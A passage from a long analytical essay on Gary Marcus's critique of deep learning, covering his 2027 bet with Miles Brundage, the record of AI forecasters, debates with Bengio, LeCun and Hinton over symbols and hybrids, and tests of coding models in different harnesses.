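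A commenter there pointed out that the dataset treats each claim separately. Even if every verdict were correct, ten true statements about chatbots' mistakes would outweigh one false conclusion that Marcus drew from them, though his readers mostly want to know about the conclusions.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges that both must accept will decide the result and can take months to do so.

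The rules forbid ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring. A task can count even if nobody has done it, as long as it is feasible with modest resources, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

At these odds, the bet tests Brundage's forecast much more than Marcus's. If p is the chance that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), or when p is about 91%. Marcus could give AI an 85% chance of succeeding and still be wise to accept. The two noted that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

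Four of the ten tasks come from a $100,000 bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022, after Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Under the terms described in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), AI would have to pass at least three of five tests that Marcus had drawn up with Davis. The tests were following films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check. Others raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk never replied.

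That may have been lucky for Marcus, because by January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of his proposed feats before 2030.

### The ten tasks in December 2026

The judges have not ruled on any task. The last column is an assessment of the evidence so far.

| Task, shortened | Evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | Models can process video, but the bet sets no pass mark | Judges must decide |
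| Answer questions about a new novel | GPT-4o did poorly on whole novels in 2024; models have improved greatly since | Probably within reach |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Models invent less than they did, but still do it | Possible with careful checking |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | SIMA 2 can follow instructions in some unfamiliar games | Not yet shown |
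| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Ordinary software can look up every case cited | Probably within reach |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI has rewritten programs of more than 500,000 lines | Depends on "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No clear example | Judges must decide |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No clear example | Judges must decide |
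| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | The Navier–Stokes proof | Judges must decide |
| Convert mathematicians' proofs into checkable form | Fermat's Last Theorem; the finite simple groups | Very probably met |

The evidence is strongest for the last task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, well within the bet's ten person-weeks. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and dozens of agents directed by the company's staff converted it in 24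 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Marcus and Brundage had made this task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI must now convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, which should rely mainly on results already in the computer libraries. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups are far harder to convert. But the AI loses if it fails on even one paper. A system that converts 97% of papers would pass about 54% of such tests (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54), while one that converts 99.5% would pass about 90%. A published proof might also be wrong, in which case no faithful conversion would pass the checker.

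The coding task is harder to judge, but length is no longer the obstacle. Jarred Sumner recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a widely used programming tool, into Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of roughly $120,000, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026).

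But in a rewrite the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and experts were in charge of both projects. The bet requires AI to work from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert, and to write code without bugs, which few human programmers manage over 10,000 lines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects the required reliability to make a large difference. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person years, but it expects the limit for 90% success to be closer to hours or days.

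Nothing comparable exists for the books and screenplays. The closest is a test in *Hurtling through 2026*, in which AI must create an original text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as an admired existing game. AI had not managed this by the middle of the year, according to the two models the author consulted. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) likewise cites Pulitzer-worthy writing as something the smartest people can do and machines can't.

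Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, and three of them call for a prizewinning book, screenplay and discovery. Even if AI does the other seven, he loses unless the judges also accept one of those three. The discovery looks most likely. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and whether OpenAI's staff, who passed ideas between groups of agents, did little enough for the proof to qualify. They could reasonably decide either way, and AI developers have another year to produce a clearer example.

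### How other forecasters did

Optimists have a poor record too. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates a similar forecast of his as mostly false. At the end of August 2026, he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no response.

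In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Taylor marks that false as well. Infobae reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, but that was about a year after the deadline and at only one company. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit among five settled forecasts, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Its misses include Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outdo radiologists within five years. However, the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, which tend to be extreme.

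Todd looked at surveys and forecasting panels as well as famous individuals, and found the opposite error. Almost everyone underestimated how much AI would improve over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in geopolitics, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

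His own forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September of that year. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly fast, came much closer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

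One-year forecasts were sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on a test of cybersecurity skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. A researcher at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, made software forecasts on 14 January 2026 and wrote the next month in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that they already felt much too conservative.

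AI's advance in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance, in July 2025. Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

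This miss outweighs a dozen correct forecasts that chatbots would keep making mistakes. Marcus's forecast was confident and specific, and the critique gave him a reason to make it, since mathematical proofs are long chains of exact reasoning. He was wrong within about 14 months. The miss shows that the critique gave him no advantage in forecasting the field where its claims about reasoning should have mattered most. It doesn't show that the critique misled him, because plenty of people who don't share his views about neural networks were just as surprised.

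Litt made a similar mistake with money at stake. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write number theory papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* within five years, for at most $100,000 each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt had conceded by August 2026.

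## What did critics and deep learning pioneers concede to each other?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, conceded that making networks larger would not be enough. They also conceded that AI needs abilities the critics had long asked for, such as reasoning in steps with abstract variables. Marcus conceded that a network might learn symbol manipulation, and that symbolic systems have no good way to learn. Neither side changed its position on how to build a system with these abilities. The pioneers wanted networks to learn whatever structure they needed.

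### The Montreal debate

Bengio and Marcus debated for two hours on 23 December 2019 at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. According to gigasquid's *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), Bengio argued that deep learning could achieve general AI by its own methods, while Marcus argued that it needed symbolic methods and ideas from other disciplines.

Marcus's best argument, which he wrote up two months later, came from ordinary computing. A microprocessor has an instruction that shifts every bit of a number by one place. It works on numbers the processor has never handled, because engineers defined it for all numbers instead of fitting it to examples. Marcus argued that operations over variables were the only known way to get this kind of reliability.

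Bengio didn't think human-like reasoning required so much. After the debate he bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people perform, with similar limits, such as handling only a few levels of recursion. He also expected them to deal with uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches that slowed down older symbolic programs. His answer works well if the aim is a machine that thinks like a person, but poorly if the aim is to keep a bank's accounts.

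AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that the two men agreed on the value of combining deep learning with other methods and differed mainly over terminology and history. Bengio talked about networks that could pass variables by name, a technique from early programming languages. Marcus admitted in his 2020 paper that the results of early hybrids were "not compelling", and that operations over variables explain nothing about learning.

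In the same paper, Marcus proposed settling the matter by checking whether the parts of a successful network map onto variables, bindings and operations. A perfect mapping would be a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, while no mapping at all would be a defeat for symbol manipulation. The circuits that Yang and colleagues found in Llama map onto variables approximately, which by this test is a partial victory for each side.

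Two larger events followed. The first, in 2020, covered AI design, neuroscience, psychology and ethics, and gigasquid thought it was not really a debate. VentureBeat's *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI in 2021* reports that Marcus repeated his list of deep learning's shortcomings there. The second, in December 2022, was about AGI, according to Stevenson (2023) in *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate*. ChatGPT had been released three weeks earlier, and VentureBeat's *What we learned about AI and deep learning in 2022* found scientists split over whether deep learning was leading to AGI or repeating the failures of earlier models.

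The linguist Noam Chomsky, one of the speakers in 2022, has long argued that language models reveal nothing about human language because they would learn languages humans could not learn just as easily as real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English, such as one with the words shuffled. The models learned these versions less well than real English. So at least some networks share some human preferences without having them built in as rules of grammar.

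### What the words mean

*DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, the organisers' page, lists five further posts that Bengio and Marcus published in the nine days after the debate. Much of the exchange was about what "deep learning" means. LeCun joined in and defined it very broadly as any network of adjustable modules trained from examples by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce the error.

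| Term | Narrow meaning | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | The kinds of network in common use | Any system of adjustable parts that learns by gradient descent |
| Symbol | A token that a programmer defines, with rules for using it | Any discrete code that stands for something |
| Hybrid | A network joined to hand-written symbolic software | Any system that uses both networks and symbols, even if it learned the symbols |

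If a network learned by gradient descent to use variables, LeCun could call it a success for deep learning in the broad sense, and Marcus could call the same network a hybrid in the broad sense.

Marcus defines symbols so broadly that an output unit standing for a word counts as one, so he thinks all current systems use them. On that definition, nobody can disagree about whether AI needs symbols. The disagreement is instead about operations that work for every value of a variable, and about who or what puts those operations into a system.

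LeCun was willing to accept the term "neurosymbolic", but not the claim that networks need a specific mechanism for manipulating symbols. Asked about such a mechanism in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, he answered "Absolutely not!" He did want designs that let deep learning systems reason, and added, "You can call this neurosymbolic if you want." Some neurosymbolic researchers also reject the standard hybrid design. In the same article, Asim Munawar of IBM said that joining separate neural and symbolic systems is "not the right approach", and that he prefers networks in which the two are indistinguishable.

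Labels can also hide what a system does. In 2019 OpenAI presented a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. A neural network controlled the fingers, but a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn. DeepLearning.AI's *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* recounts that Marcus pointed this out and others replied that, with more training, the robot could have learned to choose the turns too. That may well be true, but the robot OpenAI presented hadn't learned to do so.

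### Hinton's objection to hybrids

Hinton was the least willing to compromise. In 2015 he compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, which physicists once thought must exist because other waves need a medium to travel through. He thought researchers had made a similar mistake by assuming that minds work like computers. By Marcus's account, Hinton also called European investment in hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems a "huge mistake" and likened them to gasoline engines in the era of electric cars.

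Marcus complained that Hinton hadn't explained these views at any length in recent years. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton give the best explanation in their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, published in July 2021. A symbol has no meaningful internal structure, so a program that knows something about "Tuesday" can't apply it to "Thursday" unless somebody has recorded how the two are related. A network gives the two days similar vectors, so what it learns about one affects what it does with the other. This is an advantage, but it comes from the same overlap that worried Marcus in the case of Aunt Esther's lottery win.

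Marcus replied that AI could use symbols even if brains don't, just as computers use chips for floating-point arithmetic even though brains have none.

In the lecture, Bengio and colleagues also made the pioneers' clearest concession, that current deep learning has "fundamental deficiencies" that "cannot be overcome by scaling alone". They said networks needed far more examples than people, coped worse with change, and were only beginning to handle tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps. They then listed what symbolic AI had aimed for, including the ability to "manipulate abstract variables, types, and instances", and said they wanted networks to do all of it with vectors. They had accepted the critics' goals but not their methods, which TechTalks' *The future of deep learning, according to its pioneers* (2021) rightly took as a rejection of hybrids.

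### Built in or learned?

In 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that everyone in deep learning agrees human-like AI needs symbol manipulation, and that nobody can build human-like intelligence "just by scaling up". They narrowed the dispute to whether programmers must build in symbol manipulation or networks can learn it.

Their case against a built-in module is partly technical. Symbol manipulation has to be exact. For example, moving the parentheses in (3 − 2) − 1 to make 3 − (2 − 1) changes the answer from 0 to 2. Back-propagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error. If a module can only jump from one discrete answer to another, there is no slight change to measure, so back-propagation can't pass through it. They also argued that people invented symbols fairly late, to communicate and cooperate,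 and that most intelligence is older and works without them. Finally, researchers had been building hybrids since the 1980s and often got much worse results than with neural networks.

Marcus answered in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", meaning that a system that manipulates symbols is a hybrid even if it learned to do so. Browning and LeCun had also written that Marcus thinks a system without symbol manipulation at the start will never have it. He fairly objected that in *The Algebraic Mind* he had called learning it unlikely, not impossible. The evidence of learned variables in LLMs therefore contradicts his expectation rather than any firm claim.

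Marcus still saw a case for building symbols in. His evidence included the infant experiments, which have since failed to replicate, and the success of built-in convolution. He sorted systems into those that have symbol manipulation from the start, those that can acquire it, and those that can't, and he put current deep learning in the last group, with some caveats. On simple tasks it now belongs in the middle group, since Wu and colleagues found that a small transformer learned to track variables through a program. But Marcus had asked for *reliable* machinery, and that network also kept using a shortcut alongside the method it had learned.

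### Bengio's "system 2"

Bengio had the most detailed plan for getting networks to reason. It borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between system 1, which is fast and automatic, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. A driver on the usual route home can chat to a passenger, but may have to ask for quiet when there is a roadblock. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) argues that people use system 2 for novel situations like this, and that deep learning needs it to generalise beyond its training data.

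They proposed giving networks several further inductive biases, or built-in preferences:

- Describe the world with high-level variables that play a causal role, such as "the light is on", instead of pixels.
- Assume that a change in the data has few causes. Switching off a lamp alters every pixel in a photograph but only one fact about the room.
- Store knowledge as general rules that apply to any suitable object.
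- Let each rule depend on only a few variables.
- Explain events with short causal chains, even when the events are far apart in time.
- Let goals and context influence processing at every level.

The third item is very close to what Marcus calls operations over variables. Goyal and Bengio even say that attention "implements variable binding". Suppose an attention head identifies who performed an action, and its match scores are 4 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for "garden". The transformer raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The head then passes on a mixture of the three words' vectors in those proportions. If Mary's score were 10, her weight would be 99.98%.

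A program would set the variable to Mary. The network only approximates this, but gradient descent can train it because the weights change smoothly. Goyal and Bengio acknowledged that the network lacked discrete types, all-or-nothing choices and a stronger way of working out which rules to combine. Marcus thought, with some justification, that the whole project looked "suspiciously like" an attempt to implement the kind of reasoning for which critics had wanted symbols.

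The analogy with psychology is loose. People often compare neural networks to system 1 and symbol manipulation to system 2, but Kahneman said at a conference in February 2020 that system 1 certainly knows language.

Goyal and Bengio also noted that built-in structure works like "training data in disguise", so its advantage may shrink when real data is plentiful. That may explain why LLMs got so far without most of the items on the list. Bengio has since turned largely to safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. The design still separates a model of the world from the component that draws conclusions from it.

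### LeCun's world model

LeCun set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). At its centre is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the system takes a certain action. The system plans as follows:

1. A perception module turns what the cameras see into a vector that describes the current state.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
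3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states, with lower scores for better outcomes.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the cost, carries out the first action, and starts again.

Every part is differentiable, so the actor can use gradients to improve its plan. The world model predicts vectors instead of images, because images include details that nobody can predict and a driver doesn't need to know, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

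Marcus found this plan "remarkably close" to his own from 2020, since both called for common sense, reasoning and richer models of the world. He also noticed how much LeCun had built in. The design has six fixed modules, and part of the cost module is hard-wired and can't learn. But the world model has no explicit symbols. LeCun wanted it to learn as much as possible from scratch, while Marcus wanted AI to start with existing human knowledge.

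Meta tested part of the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new places. That is little robot data for such a result, but the tasks were short and simple.

LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). He remains certain that LLMs, though useful, won't lead to human-level intelligence (Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*). The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute him, because his complaint is mostly about understanding the physical world. But he hasn't yet shown that his own approach can match LLMs across a comparable range of tasks.

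### Sutskever and Sutton

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carried particular weight because he had helped build both the 2012 image network and OpenAI's early GPT models. In December 2024 he told a conference that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research.

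Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less promising career than a talented classmate who practised for 100. Marcus had been saying something similar since 1998, but Sutskever didn't propose symbols as the remedy. A few days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The following year was consistent with both claims. Models improved quickly, but in November 2026 none of the models Epoch AI tested met the standard it sets for its own staff.

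Rich Sutton raised a more fundamental objection in September 2025. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that LLMs learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. They have no goal outside the text, so in normal use they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing, and they don't learn from surprises. Patel suggested that imitating people might give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. He also noted that models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which seems to require the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning by computation, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world responds.

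Patel's suggestion has held up so far, since reasoning models start from imitation and then learn from rewards. Sutton's point about learning on the job still applies to any model whose weights stay fixed after training. By August 2026 he estimated that LLMs made up roughly a quarter of intelligence, and his company was trying to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital.

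Critics can quote Sutton against LLMs, but he disagrees with them about the importance of language. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. Fodor and Marcus treated the structure of language as some of the best evidence about how thought works.

### Did the two sides converge?

Marcus exaggerated when he called LeCun's 2022 position "a monumental concession". In 2015 the three pioneers had written that AI needed to replace rules for manipulating symbols with operations on large vectors. In 2021 they still favored vector operations, but they more readily admitted that AI had to manipulate abstract variables and that existing networks did this badly. Other researchers went further. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented a widely used recurrent network, wrote in 2022 that neurosymbolic AI was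 the most promising approach to broad AI.

The biggest gains in reasoning since then came from training LLMs with reinforcement learning, which neither side had put at the centre of its plans. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had a trained LLM write out its reasoning on problems with known answers. A simple program rewarded the model when its final answer was right and in the required format. Nobody showed this version, R1-Zero, how to reason, yet its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. LeCun and Marcus had agreed in 2022 that reinforcement learning wasn't enough by itself. They may have been right, since DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text, but neither had expected the combination to improve reasoning so much.

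Critics reply that written-out steps are strings of discrete symbols, which the model can read back and use, and that the program that marks the answers is symbolic too. On this view, networks got better at reasoning when developers let them work with symbols outside their own vectors. The small transformers support this view, since they couldn't learn multiplication until they had practised with written steps.

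Reasoning models are good evidence for the value of explicit steps, but they don't vindicate built-in rules. GPT-2 also wrote in discrete tokens, and it reasoned terribly. Newer models reason better because they were trained differently, and the network still generates each step with no rule to guarantee that it follows from the last. Bengio's description of system 2 fits these models better than anything Marcus or LeCun proposed, because they work slowly, in words, a little at a time. But DeepSeek got this behaviour by rewarding correct answers, without adding the causal variables or all-or-nothing choices that Bengio had thought were missing.

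## What would show that the critics were right?

No single finding would show that the critics were right, because they made a claim about minds and also gave advice to engineers, and evidence can support one while weakening the other. A network that learns its own variables fits the critics' account of the mind, but it gives engineers less reason to build variables in. Supporting the advice requires evidence that adding symbolic parts makes a system work better. Tools that run code help with some tasks, but tests of coding agents in 2026 found that performance depended much more on the neural network than on how elaborate the software around it was.

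### What each view predicts inside a network

Marcus described the eliminative view in 1998 as the claim that scientific theories can drop symbol manipulation and describe the mind only as a network of connected nodes. On the implementational view, the symbols are real and the network runs them, as a chip runs a spreadsheet. The chip helps explain why the spreadsheet is slow or crashes, but the formula explains why the total is right. Chater and Oaksford agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this made it irrelevant.

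Pinker and Prince also described a middle position they called revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism. On this view, discoveries about networks could greatly change the theory of symbols without replacing it. Their separate treatment of regular and irregular verbs was another compromise.

These views make different predictions about a capable network that reads "Mary lent John her car" and then says who has the car. If the network implements symbols, it should contain a slot for the borrower, currently filled by John. If researchers overwrite John with Peter in that slot, the network should answer "Peter", and the same edit should work for any name. If the eliminative view is right, the information is spread over patterns that also encode cars, lending and both people, rather than held in a slot, so no edit would change only the borrower. A revisionist would expect a slot with odd properties,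 such as working less well when the two names are similar.

The circuits researchers have found in language models so far fit the revisionist position best, because edits to them usually work but similar items can interfere. Most of that evidence comes from short, artificial tasks.

Nobody designed those circuits. If a network has to develop something close to variables in order to predict text, then variables are probably very useful for handling language, as the critics have said since 1988. But a developer who gets variables from ordinary training has little reason to add them by hand. The evidence could instead have weakened the critics' account of thinking while supporting their case for adding symbolic components. Capable networks might have contained nothing like a variable and still made errors that an added symbolic component could fix.

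Even the support for the account of the mind is indirect. People wrote the training text, so a network could learn symbolic structure from their writing even if brains produce that structure in some other way.

### The four requests of 2020

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus set out what he wanted engineers to build. His goal was "robust" AI, which could apply what it knows to a wide range of problems as reliably as an ordinary adult. He asked for four things:

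1. A hybrid architecture, in which networks learn from data and symbolic operations handle abstractions. Marcus cited a network that could add up six ones but failed at seven, and compared it to a program whose loops work only for counts below seven.
2. Large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal. People know that if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or colour. They also know that it probably won't end up 300 metres away.
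3. Reasoning procedures that can use this knowledge without taking impossibly long.
4. Cognitive models, which are internal records of who and what is where, updated as things change. A video game keeps this kind of record of each character's location, health and possessions.

Marcus wrote that without detailed internal models of the world, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2". Today's LLMs don't resemble GPT-2. Either they have learned internal models of roughly the kind he meant, or such models are less necessary than he thought. Both possibilities weaken the case for building the models by hand, though LLMs are still less reliable than he wanted.

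Marcus now counts the hybrid architecture as achieved and expects the other three to follow. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) summarises what he thinks is still missing, including better ways to build world models, reason about time and space, and derive structured representations from raw data.

### From o3 to Claude Code

Marcus first claimed vindication in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. In one of his examples, ChatGPT made a crossword grid without running code and included the non-word "RCRCT", while o3 used code to build valid grids quickly. His main evidence was a graph from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, which showed much higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, with tools than without them. Marcus inferred that many recent improvements probably came from symbolic tools rather than scaling.

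Comparing a model with and without tools is the right kind of test, but it doesn't show that tools explain most of the progress over time. Showing that would also require comparing older and newer models that have the same tools. And when a model uses a tool to run code, the network still writes the code. Marcus acknowledged this and noted that the code could be faulty when a problem was unfamiliar.

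Marcus found a bigger example in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 31 March 2026, Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the company had accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update, exposing how the product worked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April, Marcus gave Claude Code that description. He pointed to a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, with 486 branch points (places where the program chooses between actions) and conditions nested 12 deep. He thought Anthropic had turned to classical symbolic AI because it couldn't trust an LLM to match patterns reliably. He wrote that Claude Code was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

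The leaked code is weak evidence for that. A count of branch points measures how tangled a program is, and a payroll system could have far more. According to gentic.news (2026), in an AI-written summary of a programmer's analysis, the 3,167 lines were a single function that handled the agent's main loop, interruptions, rate limits and logging in to Amazon's cloud service. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) places the main loop in a different file, of 1,729 lines. Whichever is right, much of print.ts seems to be ordinary housekeeping that contains no knowledge of programming, and Marcus himself called the symbolic part "a mess".

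### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Two Google DeepMind systems are much better examples, because their symbolic parts do some of the reasoning. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests additions to a diagram, such as a new point, and a deduction engine works out what follows from them. AlphaProof relies on the proof checker Lean to reject invalid steps. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) claimed both as successes for his side, and DeepMind calls AlphaGeometry "a neuro-symbolic system". But a year later, general-purpose models did better at the Mathematical Olympiad without a proof checker, so hybrids were the first systems to produce medal-level answers but not the only ones.

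The difference between these systems and Claude Code's housekeeping is roughly the distinction that Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) draw in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* between encouraging a model to obey a rule and enforcing the rule. Training can make violations rarer, but a separate component that checks every output can reject them all. The ability to reject every violation is the best engineering reason to want a hybrid, and more training data doesn't provide it.

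But the guarantee depends on the network labelling the world correctly. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system with a rule that it must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network could learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and the system would still make every decision in training correctly. If engineers reused those labels in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, the ambulance would not stop for people. Geometry and formal proof largely avoid this problem because their inputs are already symbols, which may be part of why hybrids have done so well there.

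Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, use the two DeepMind systems as their main case studies. They call neurosymbolic AI a promising and "perhaps only" way past the limits of purely neural and purely symbolic systems, and describe it as probably necessary but not sufficient. In a footnote, they ask whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, but they write, "We gloss over the point here." The claims about o3 and Claude Code depend on that point, because an interpreter only runs the program it is given, while a solver searches for an answer itself.

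### Could anything count against the claim?

All software contains conditionals and loops. Even GPT-2 needed a program that took the network's prediction, chose a token, added it to the text and repeated the process until it reached a limit. If a loop with conditions makes a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-2 was neurosymbolic too, although Marcus uses it as his example of a pure LLM. GPT-2 would also count under the computer scientist Henry Kautz's well-known classification, which *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out, because one category covers systems that take in and produce symbols but do all their processing with a network. In the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a commenter objected that if a Python interpreter is a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

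Marcus answers that a hybrid was always his proposal. Asked in May 2026 why he treated the labs' use of such tools as a failure, Marcus (2026) replied on X that he saw it as "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. The record supports him, since his 2018 paper already proposed a hybrid and prominent researchers did disagree. Hinton said in 2018 that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake", and reports that LeCun called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn.

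So Marcus hasn't changed his position, but that doesn't make it testable. Every useful AI product will include some conventional code, and if any amount of it counts as symbol manipulation, no future product could prove him wrong. A fair version of the claim would say that the symbolic part does something the network can't do as well, so performance should fall when engineers simplify or remove that part. Several groups ran similar experiments in 2026, though most were trying to compare products rather than settle this argument.

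### The same model in different harnesses

A harness is the ordinary software around a model, which sends it instructions, runs the commands it produces and feeds the results back. If Claude Code is a good harness because it is complex, the same model should do worse in a simpler one. A popular simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, is roughly a hundred lines long. It gives the model only a command line as a tool and doesn't shorten long conversations. Its standing instructions take up about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions.

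Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in both of these and in OpenCode, an open-source product. The tasks were real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. Liu and Han repeated many runs unchanged, because a model doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time. The table shows results for four of the models on the 45 hardest tasks, each rated as more than an hour's work for a person. Where there are several numbers, each is a separate run.

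| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

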